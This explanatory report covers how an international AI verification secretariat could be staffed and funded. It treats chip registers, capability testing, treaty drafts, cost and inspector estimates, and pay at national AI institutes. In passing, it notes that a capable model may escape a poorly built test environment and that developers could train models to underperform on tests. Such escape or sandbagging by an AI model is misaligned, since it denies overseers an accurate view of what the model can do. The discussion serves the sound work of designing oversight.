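# Staffing and funding an international AI verification secretariat

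## What an AI verification secretariat would do, and how such bodies are staffed and paid for

An AI verification secretariat would be the permanent staff of an international body that checks whether states comply with a treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence. Nobody has created one. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has done comparable work on chemical weapons since 1997. In both, all the member states meet once a year, a smaller council supervises the work between meetings, and a technical secretariat under a director-general employs the inspectors, analysts and administrators.

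The states that a secretariat inspects also approve its budget, pay most of it and supply many of its specialists. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates have worked under this awkward arrangement for decades. An AI inspectorate would too, and it would face a newer difficulty because many of the people who best understand the technology it inspects work for a small number of companies.

### What there would be to check

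Verification means checking by inspection, monitoring or testing whether a state does what a treaty requires, so the work depends on what the treaty limits. Draft treaties differ in their mix of limits, but most of the work is finding out where the chips are, what data centres run, what models can do, and whether banned research continues.

Chips are the most tangible thing a secretariat could check. Developers train the largest AI models on specialised processors, tens of thousands of them or more, whose processing power is called compute. A secretariat could keep a register of these chips. Manufacturers would report the serial number of each one that leaves the factory, owners would report where it went, and inspectors would visit sites to compare the machines with the declarations. This would require chip engineers who can tell a genuine part from a relabelled one and spot a tampered seal,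 and data-centre engineers who can tell from a power feed or cooling plant that a building draws more electricity than its declared equipment explains. Analysts would also have to trace sales and resales, because smuggled chips would not be declared.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. The same hardware can train a new model, which a treaty might forbid, or answer customers' questions with an old one, which it would probably allow. Large training runs keep thousands of chips exchanging data almost constantly for weeks. This pattern is visible in network traffic and power draw, though a determined operator could obscure it. For a stronger check, the operator would log its work and save intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would then repeat a randomly chosen part of the run on machines they trust and see whether they get the declared result.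 This would require machine-learning engineers, who can read training code and know how much variation between two runs is normal.

Security specialists would matter just as much. They would build the trusted machines and keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other trade secrets from leaking through the inspection. A state will not let inspectors in if it expects them to take its companies' most valuable property.

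Testers find out what a model can do by giving it tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or doing a day of a research engineer's work, and scoring the results. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out abilities that a plain question would miss. The testers would be machine-learning engineers of the kind that AI companies hire, working with specialists in fields like biology and computer security. They would also need a secure place to run the tests, since a capable model may break out of a badly built test environment.

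Banned research is the hardest to detect, because there may be no physical object to find. A small team with a legal number of chips could work on a forbidden training method and leave little more than some code and a few conversations. The secretariat's staff would look for such work as intelligence analysts do, using publications, job advertisements, purchasing records, satellite images, interviews and tips from insiders. At least one of them would also need enough research experience to recognise forbidden work from fragments.

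### Counting machines and judging models

An inspector can count machines without being as skilled as the people who built or run them, but judging what a model can do may require nearly as much skill as its developer has. This difference causes most of the staffing problem.

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 1%, to another site. An inspector draws serial numbers at random from the declaration and looks for each chip. If a fraction *f* is missing, the chance that *n* checks find at least one missing chip is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, or about 95% for 300 checks when *f* is 0.01. The operator's engineers can't change these odds, however skilled they are, but they can cheat in other ways, by forging chips or running an undeclared site. Detecting forgeries takes a few very good specialists to design a reliable check once, after which ordinary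 trained inspectors can apply it anywhere. Finding hidden sites takes analysts. Either way, the secretariat needs a small core of experts and a larger staff it can train itself.

A test result shows only that a model can do at least as much as it did on the test. When a model fails a task, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not find the way to bring it out. To certify that a model falls below some threshold, the testers need grounds for thinking that nobody else would have got much more out of it. The obvious comparison is with the developer's own team, who know how they trained the model and which tools suit it. A developer who wants to stay under the threshold also has a motive to give the testers poor access, or to train the model to do badly on the tests.

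How closely inspectors' skills must match the developer's is debatable. Proving that a model has crossed a threshold is fairly easy, since one good demonstration is enough and any competent engineer can repeat it. Top skill is needed to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, and a decision to permit release would rest on that finding. A treaty could require developers to make this case themselves, with inspectors auditing the procedure, which would reduce the number of elite testers a secretariat needs. But such an audit catches carelessness more reliably than fraud, and the auditors would still need to know how to search thoroughly for a dangerous ability in order to judge whether the developer had done so.

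The other option is to write the treaty so that the question rarely comes up. If states agree to forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, inspectors can enforce the rule largely by counting chips and checking workloads. This rule would be cruder, because compute is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, developers get more ability out of the same number of chips, so the limit would need revising, with competent advice. Still, a treaty built on chip limits could rely mostly on staff who can be trained for the job, while one built on capability thresholds would probably commit the secretariat to competing with AI companies for the same engineers every year.

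### Where the staff can come from

International bodies have five main ways of getting the people they need, and most of them use several at once.

- Direct employment puts people on the body's own payroll, answerable to its director-general. Its weakness is pay, because most UN bodies follow shared salary scales (the UN common system) that take little account of what the best AI engineers can earn elsewhere.
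- Under secondment a government lends one of its employees to the body for a few years, often while still paying the salary. The person's career remains in the hands of the government that lent them, so their loyalty is open to doubt even when their work is not.
- Cost-free experts are specialists who work inside the secretariat at a member state's expense, an arrangement with a long record at the IAEA. Only states with money and specialists to spare can offer them, which gives those states more weight in the technical work than the others have.
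- A roster is a list of outside experts who have trained for inspections and can join one at short notice. They have other jobs, and they may be unavailable, out of practice or in a conflict of interest on the day the secretariat needs them.
- Contracted laboratories do the technical work outside the secretariat, as national laboratories do when they analyse samples for the OPCW. Each laboratory sits in some country, under its laws and usually on its payroll, so the secretariat needs a way to check the checkers.

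Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or take instructions from any government, and other international bodies have similar rules for their employees. Staff on loan may sign the same undertaking, but they know who will employ them afterwards. However, many of the people with the relevant skills work for governments and the companies they regulate, so a secretariat that refused all staff on loan could end up independent and unable to do the harder half of its job. The trade-off is sharpest for model testing, while counting chips depends far less on borrowed staff.

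### Where the money can come from

The channels for money are fewer.

- Assessed contributions are compulsory yearly payments that members owe according to an agreed scale, usually with richer states paying more. A state that pays late or not at all runs up arrears, and a secretariat has little power to collect them, as the cash crises of 2026 have again made plain.
- Voluntary contributions are gifts from states or other donors, often for one named purpose. The donor picks the purpose and can stop giving at any time, which makes them a poor basis for permanent jobs.
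- Fees are charges for a service, such as an inspection or a licence, that the inspected party pays. They tie the inspectors' income to the people they inspect, and it falls whenever there is less to inspect.
- A levy is a charge on an activity whose proceeds are reserved for a stated purpose; a compute levy, for instance, would fall on AI chips, data-centre capacity or computing use. National authorities would normally have to collect it, so a government that wanted to starve the secretariat could hold back the proceeds.

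Member states keep some control over the money under all four arrangements. A secretariat's vulnerability depends on how many separate decisions it would take to cut off its funding, and how soon the cut would affect its work. Assessed contributions from a few large payers are fragile by this measure, even though they have the strongest legal basis of the four.

A secretariat short of assessed contributions tends to fill the gap with earmarked gifts and experts lent by governments. Both make it more dependent on the few governments that can afford to provide them.

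### The September 2026 call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), available on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It contains three requests. First, companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. Second, governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on expertise and trusted evaluation. Third, UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene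 states when models cross capability thresholds.

The list has 22 names. They include Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland, so the list covers 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remains open to others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch.

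The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers and are the two largest payers on the UN's scale of assessments. A secretariat with only the signatories as members would have few frontier models to inspect and a small budget, and many of the engineers it wanted to recruit would live in countries outside the treaty.

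Of the two largest absentees, the United States is more opposed than China. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. After meeting Xi Jinping, he explained his lack of interest in closer cooperation by saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Inspection involves opening up, so this objection is more fundamental than one about cost or UN bureaucracy. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that he wanted a consensus-based global framework at an early date. His statement is favourable to an institution in general but does not commit Beijing to giving access to its data centres.

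Supporters also disagree on the body's form. Støre compared it to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). According to the Romanian outlet DCNews, in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb also prefers something like the IAEA within the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN label. In the same report, Støre suggested that the G7 and the G20 might take up the subject because they are more focused. Neither group has a permanent secretariat or compulsory dues, so a body started there would have to build its staffing and funding from scratch.

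Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed in the General Assembly that states consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, following the UN's approach to climate change, the Irish Times reported. The climate secretariat mostly organises negotiations and reviews of the reports that states write about themselves. A similar body for AI would cost far less than an inspectorate and need few machine-learning engineers, but it could verify very little on its own.

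The call contains no budget, staffing plan or scale of contributions. It is not binding, and it neither creates an agency nor sets the thresholds that would trigger action, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Nor does it ask for a slowdown, DCNews reported. Its wording does suggest a need for staff who can evaluate models, because an institution that convenes states when models cross capability thresholds has to know when this happens, and counting chips cannot show that.

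A later declaration, which France led and Canada joined, had the same gap. Governments and AI companies made a non-binding agreement to share information about serious incidents and to work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content but that the declaration would never work with "no people to do the follow-ups" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

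No AI secretariat has ever hired an inspector or billed a member state, so all the evidence on how to staff and fund one is indirect. Some of it comes from attempts to design such a body and estimate its costs, and some from national AI institutes that already recruit the same engineers. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates and two UN commissions that worked in Iraq have decades of experience with employed and borrowed staff, and field exercises and blind laboratory tests measure how well such people perform. The evidence on funding includes the construction and running costs of the nuclear-test monitoring network, the payment records of the treaty bodies, and a few levies that industries already pay to international organisations. Each of these is only partly comparable to an AI secretariat, and the most common difference is how scarce the necessary skills are.

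## Published proposals for an AI secretariat and their cost estimates

Several groups have drafted treaties or charters for an international AI body since 2023, and governments signed an actual one in July 2026. The drafts describe divisions, voting and inspection rights in detail but contain little about staff and money. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl 2024) gives the clearest cost estimate, $50 million to $500 million a year for a body that enforces standards. The number of inspectors is even less certain, because it depends on how small a group of chips the treaty covers.

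### Two treaties to prevent superintelligence

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with something like present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty published with it would limit AI training and create an International Superintelligence Agency to check compliance. Under Article III, all members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to adopt a budget recommended by a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on this council but no veto. A large contributor could therefore be outvoted on the budget, and could then only withhold its money.

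The agency's technical secretariat would start with seven divisions. One would track chips and monitor chip factories, and another would check what the chips are used for. Both could train many of their own inspectors. The divisions for research controls and technical reviews would need staff experienced in machine learning. A fifth would pool information from members and other sources, and would need analysts whom rival intelligence services are all willing to trust. The sixth would handle finance and administration, and the seventh legal questions.

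Assessed contributions would pay for the regular budget, on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling that the council sets. The UN caps each state's share at 22%, so with the same ceiling a single default would cost the agency at most about a fifth of its income. Members could also make voluntary contributions, but only for safety research, capacity-building and similar cooperation, so inspections would not depend on donors. Article III sets no headcount, no rules on recruitment or pay, and no penalty for late payment.

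*Article IX* of the same treaty adds work that has little to do with chips. Agency staff would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics, keep track of where they live and work, and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI companies.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keep the seven divisions but change who controls and pays for them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Their council at first consists only of the United States and China, which decide by consensus and pay the whole regular budget on a scale they agree between themselves. If they split it evenly, a default by either would remove half the money. Either could also block the budget by not agreeing to it.

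The United States and China would depend on the secretariat less than these terms suggest, because each would run its own verification effort on top of its existing intelligence services. The secretariat would have to pass everything it learns to both. A training run above 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of training compute) could start only after on-site inspectors representing both countries had approved it in writing. American and Chinese staff would also interview researchers and serve as embedded auditors, whereas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the agency's own staff do this. Staff paid by the two governments would therefore do much of the hardest work, and the secretariat would mainly set standards and coordinate.

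This is a realistic answer to distrust between two rivals but a poor one for other countries, which would be assured only as far as they trusted Washington or Beijing. It also shifts the recruitment problem more than it solves it, since the two governments would have to find the engineers instead.

But a halt might make the engineers easier to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, and they expect the agreement could put some technical experts out of work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent. A secretariat could hire some of the experts who lose their jobs.

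### Designs that leave more to national regulators

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor firms and facilities, and promote research and shared access, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. It would develop in five phases from the work of national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models), with data-centre inspections last. Even then, inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, perhaps just to check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to be made up of US allies than to include China.

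Belfield's section on the agency contains no budget or headcount, but it suggests that the first staff might come from the British and American institutes, which had already agreed to explore exchanges of personnel. He also wants a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits, whose host governments have had to supply the staff each time. There is a precedent for slow growth in the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 but agreed its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. Growing slowly would allow a secretariat to put off its hardest hiring for years. Scher and colleagues' proposal leaves no room for that delay, because they want monitoring of every cluster above 10,000 high-end chips to begin on the day the agreement takes effect.

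*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. National regulators would apply the standards to firms, and members would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries. This would need far fewer international staff than certifying companies directly. For example, if the organisation examined 50 states a year and sent six people to each for ten days, it would need 3,000 person-days of fieldwork, or 30 people who each spend 100 days a year in the field.

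Engineers would still be in demand, because every state with serious AI developers would need a regulator able to supervise those developers. The weak point is a government that wants to cheat, since it controls the regulator whose work the organisation certifies. Trager and colleagues accept less direct inspection partly because states with leading laboratories fear that international monitors would leak their technology. The organisation could offer to monitor firms directly for states that lack the expertise, which would pool scarce staff.

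### Curl's estimate and principles

Curl, then a law student at Harvard, reviewed the annual budgets of 20 international bodies, ranging from $10 million for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to the $3 billion that states spend on the International Space Station. He grouped them by function and used each group to estimate a cost range for an AI body with the same function. Building scientific consensus would cost $5 million to $50 million a year, and joint research $1 billion to $10 billion. Political coordination and standards enforcement, which includes inspection, would each cost $50 million to $500 million. Curl calls the existing budgets imperfect proxies.

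He adds five principles for raising the money, which make a useful test of the treaty drafts.

1. Assessments should follow what members gain from the organisation. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges by the tonnage of a state's merchant fleet. A UN-derived scale fails this test, because a small state hosting many large data centres would pay little and take up a lot of the inspectors' time.
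2. Members in trouble should get flexible terms, and members who simply don't pay should face penalties. CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended Greece's fees during its debt crisis, while the UN suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023. An inspectorate has fewer penalties available than most bodies, because it can't punish a state by no longer inspecting it.
3. The core work should survive the loss of all voluntary contributions. These make up over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, and some observers blamed its slowness to declare the coronavirus an emergency on fear of losing China's. Both superintelligence treaties pass on paper.
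4. Formal rules should govern earmarked gifts. Curl borrows three from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: a minimum number of donors per project, a cap on any one donor's share, and a list of acceptable restrictions.
5. The organisation should earn some of its own income, for instance by charging for audits.

Curl multiplies about 45 firms able to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose ones) by about $200,000 per audit and gives the result as $10 million a year. The product is actually $9 million, which would cover 18% of the budget at the low end of his range and under 2% at the high end. To cover the whole budget, each firm would have to pay between $1.1 million and $11 million a year. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley financial reporting rules, so the lower figure would be affordable. But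 with only 45 firms paying, a merger or two would leave a noticeable gap in the budget.

### Whether a nuclear budget transfers to AI

A lot depends on whether the IAEA's costs are a fair guide to those of an AI inspectorate. Curl doubts that nuclear enforcement carries over easily to AI, because many companies, research groups and governments build AI models while only a few countries build nuclear weapons. Belfield argues the reverse, because he thinks frontier governance can concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. He writes that the goods covered by nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

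Belfield's argument is stronger for the work of visiting buildings and counting machines. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and a treaty limited to large data centres would probably cover a similar number of sites or fewer. The comparison overstates the cost in one respect, because the IAEA's total budget also pays for promoting nuclear energy and research.

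Several costs have no good nuclear equivalent, however, including higher pay and the computing that inspectors need to repeat samples of declared training runs. The computing cost is small if the treaty keeps training small. At the throughput Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips (an Nvidia processor used as the standard unit) could repeat all of the largest run they would allow, 10^24 FLOP, in 12 days. Belfield's treaty would permit frontier training, and he expects a run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Repeating 1% of that would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly eight months, and at 2025 prices those chips would cost about $3 billion. Repeating 0.01% would take the same chips just over two days, so the secretariat's budget would depend heavily on how small a sample the members accepted as proof.

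The most serious difference from nuclear verification is the rate of change. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb barely changes from one decade to the next, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold a year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. To keep covering models of the same ability, a treaty would have to lower its compute threshold and inspect more sites every year, with a budget that its members might prefer to freeze. Scher and colleagues want to ban research on better training methods largely for this reason. Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead, so that the rules apply only to the few largest systems. This would keep the workload steady, but models that had been at the frontier a few years before would gradually stop being monitored.

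A nuclear budget is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of a treaty that limits chips and training, but it is closer to a minimum for one that permits frontier development and tests the results. Curl thinks money is the smaller obstacle. He argues that the countries that control the AI hardware supply chain can already set standards and write export controls with a few allies, so they have little reason to cede control to an international body.

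### How many inspectors

A staffing estimate can also start from the inspection workload. If 500 sites each receive four visits a year, and each visit requires four inspectors for four days, the inspections take 500 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 32,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the secretariat needs 320 inspectors.

The treaty drafts support some of these assumptions. Scher and colleagues would require states to update their register of chips at least every 90 days, which fits four visits a year. They also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered site within 12 hours from an international airport, so four days might mean two of travel and two of work. Checking 300 randomly chosen chips gives a 95% chance of noticing that 1% are missing, and four people could do this in two days at about 38 chips per person per day. If the secretariat covered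 700 facilities, as the IAEA does, instead of 500, it would need 448 inspectors. The 100 field days per inspector per year are a guess, to be compared with what real inspectorates achieve. Halving them to 50 would double the number of inspectors needed.

The number of sites matters far more than any of these factors, and it depends on the smallest cluster the treaty covers. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. For their timetable, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters with at least *x* chips is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). Lowering the threshold tenfold then multiplies the number of sites by 10^*a*, which is ten if *a* is 1 and about three if *a* is 0.5. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that 500 sites have 10,000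 H100-equivalents or more, and it keeps the visiting pattern above.

| Smallest cluster inspected (H100-equivalents) | Sites if *a* = 0.5 | Inspectors | Sites if *a* = 1 | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160 | 100 | 50 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 320 | 500 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 50,000 | 32,000 |
| 16 | 12,500 | 8,000 | 312,500 | 200,000 |

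The columns for *a* = 0.5 are probably more accurate. When *a* is 1, every tenfold band of sizes holds the same total number of chips, but Scher and colleagues write that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, which implies a lower value. Even at *a* = 0.5, lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 16 would require 25 times as many inspectors. The inspectors would also have to find the small sites first. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100.

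They propose requiring owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move their chips to a manageable number of secure facilities and use them remotely. This would bring the number of sites closer to the figure in the 1,000-chip row, and chip owners would bear much of the expense that the secretariat avoids. The secretariat's workload would peak in the first two years, before the moves were complete, when it would also be least experienced.

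Quarterly visits may not be enough, though. Scher and colleagues ask for continuous on-site verification, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, 500 sites would need 1,000 inspectors. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five staff per site. If the United States and China each insisted on having their own person there, 500 sites would need 5,000 staff. Instruments can replace many of these people. The IAEA uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, or about two cameras and 33 seals for each declared facility. Comparable instruments for AI chips are immature, and Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips to be two to five years away.

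Other duties add less. Scher and colleagues allow up to 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in each country. If the United States and China each had the full 20, with a team of ten spending ten days on each, that would take 4,000 person-days, or 40 more inspectors. Interviewing 5,000 researchers once a year, with two interviewers spending a day on each, would take another 100 staff. But extending the interviews to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take 1,400 staff, more than the chip inspections at the 10,000-chip threshold. Verifying a research ban could therefore take as much labour as verifying chip limits, and the interviewers would need more expertise than chip inspectors.

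With the threshold at 10,000 chips, the visits, challenge inspections and 5,000 interviews require about 460 field staff. Curl's range works out to between $109,000 and $1.1 million per field worker, which has to cover analysts, managers, laboratories, travel and security as well as salaries. The bottom of his range looks too low for a body that visits sites regularly, and the top looks adequate. A threshold of 16 chips would require 8,000 inspectors, and even $500 million would then provide only $62,500 for each, which wouldn't pay for the inspectors themselves.

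Because the two rough methods agree this closely, a treaty covering only large data centres is unlikely to cost as little as $10 million or as much as $10 billion a year. The same arithmetic can be used to identify treaties with inconsistent provisions, such as a very low chip threshold and an IAEA-sized staff. It can't be used to predict whether governments would pay or good engineers would apply, because both calculations assume that they would.

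### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have so far chosen something much less ambitious than the treaty drafts. On 16 July 2026, at China's invitation, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered there. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as well as Kenya and South Africa, which both backed the Finnish and Norwegian call two months later. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement article by article.

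The organisation's functions include matching the supply of AI with demand among its members, building capacity, aligning standards and supporting open-source development. Inspection isn't among them, so the closest comparison is Curl's political coordination category. The organisation has only two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat, and Magliveras reports nothing about how the Secretariat would recruit or pay its staff.

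Article 9 provides for three kinds of income. The first is members' annual contributions. The Council sets their scale, based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, uses to charge its own members, and may also consider each state's level of development and capacity to pay. The second is money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, if the Council approves it and it doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. The third is revenue from cooperative projects. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model, which has ten classes and an additional one for the least developed countries.

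Compared with Curl's principles, the clause does have a rule for outside gifts, though a general one, and it allows project income. Postal classes are no more related to AI than the UN scale is. Company donations are tolerable in a body that matches suppliers with customers, but in an inspectorate the same clause would let the inspected firms pay the inspectors and choose how much to give.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. When consensus fails, the Council can act by a two-thirds majority, with a quorum of two-thirds of the members. Magliveras warns that the organisation could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement. With three members, two states could adopt the first budget and the scale of contributions, and 26 other signatories would then have to decide whether to join on those terms. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and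 still owes its unpaid contributions. The Council must adopt financial regulations to settle the details of what each state would owe.

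## Pay and hiring at national AI institutes

The cost and staffing estimates for the draft treaties assume that good engineers would apply for the jobs. Three public bodies already try to hire such engineers, and their records are the closest available test of that assumption. The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, but has no AI law to enforce. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

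### Three hiring records

The EU office hires on ordinary EU terms and has struggled to recruit, partly because of low pay. Its job adverts offered $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes the office in about September 2025. Technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn seven-figure packages. Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office had still not filled the posts of head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, the second about nine months after applications closed. At least two of its staff had left that year for the UK institute.

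The EU AI Office's headcount has changed little. In May 2024 the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that more than 140 people would work there from its opening that June. By autumn 2025 it had a little over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In June 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

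The office is recruiting again. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 contract posts for 2027, subject to the EU's budget. The Commission wants people who can evaluate models, protect model weights, audit AI systems and understand AI chips and data centres. An AI verification secretariat would need almost exactly the same skills.

The UK institute is the strongest recruiter of the three. In August 2025, two years after it started, it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. DSIT, the government department that runs it, reported over 100 technical staff in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 and said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million),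 as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Many of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from industry or intelligence. In June 2026 it had an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and a chief technology officer from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left Google DeepMind to join. By November the institute's *Careers* page described Irving as its former chief scientist, though he may have moved to another role there. The institute had no technical vacancies that month, possibly because it was fully staffed or was waiting for the new funding.

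The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. The IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, as FedScoop reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In December 2025 the centre advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200. If it spent the whole $10 million on salaries at the top of that range, it could employ 51 people.

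Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports instead that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork. Chris Fall, who got the job, resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

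### UN salaries beside theirs

The IAEA and most UN bodies pay professional staff a tax-free base salary that depends on grade, plus a post adjustment that rises and falls with the cost of living at the duty station, as set out in the IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff*. An experienced engineer would normally enter at P-3, P-4 or P-5, which require about five, seven and ten years of experience. In Vienna, starting pay at these grades, including the post adjustment, has recently been very roughly $100,000, $120,000 and $140,000 a year. The exact sums change with exchange rates and seniority.

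| Employer | Approximate yearly pay | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000 | Low EU tax only |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 ($87,000–$195,000) | Normal UK tax |
| US centre, research scientist | $121,000–$195,000 | Normal US tax |
| UN body in Vienna, P-3 to P-5 | $100,000–$140,000 | None |
| Leading AI companies | Often over $1,000,000 | Normal tax |

UN pay compares better with pay at the national institutes than its reputation suggests. A specialist on the UK institute's top salary of £145,000 takes home about £89,000 ($119,000) after income tax and national insurance, which is about the same as a new P-4 in Vienna. UN staff from abroad can also get help with rent, school fees and travel home, although these benefits matter less to young, single engineers than to families. So a secretariat on ordinary UN terms could probably compete with the best national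 institutes on pay, at least for people willing to move to its host city.

A secretariat paying P-4 salaries could not compete with AI companies on pay. An engineer in California who earns $1 million keeps a little over half after tax, which is still more than four times the P-4 figure. US federal salaries have the same problem, since they stop at around $250,000. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls that a fraction of what industry offers even to median AI talent.

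### What has helped institutes hire

The UK institute uses an allowance to pay specialists more than civil service pay scales permit. At its highest level a specialist receives a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for technical roles. The government pays a 28.97% pension contribution on the base alone. The allowance therefore almost doubles the salary without changing the grade or increasing the pension. A UN body could in principle do the same if its members accepted that a machine-learning engineer would earn far more than a lawyer of the same rank.

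The allowance can't be the whole explanation for the UK institute's success, because the US centre has had very different results with almost the same top salary. The US centre advertised up to $195,200, compared with about $194,500 in the UK. The two differ in budget, leadership and who may apply. Better pay still seems to be necessary, since the EU office lost staff to a better-paying employer.

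A secretariat could also stay outside the UN pay system, as CERN does. CERN's member states decide its salaries and contract terms without consulting the UN, which makes it a good legal precedent. It is weaker evidence on recruitment, because particle physicists have few other places to do the same work and no company offers them several times the salary for it, while AI engineers often get such offers.

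Short fixed terms suit people who would never apply for a career in government. The EU office's new contracts run for one year at first and six at most. A secretariat that used such terms would have to recruit constantly. With 200 specialists on three-year terms, it would need to replace about 67 a year, or about 33 on six-year terms. For comparison, the EU office recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024.

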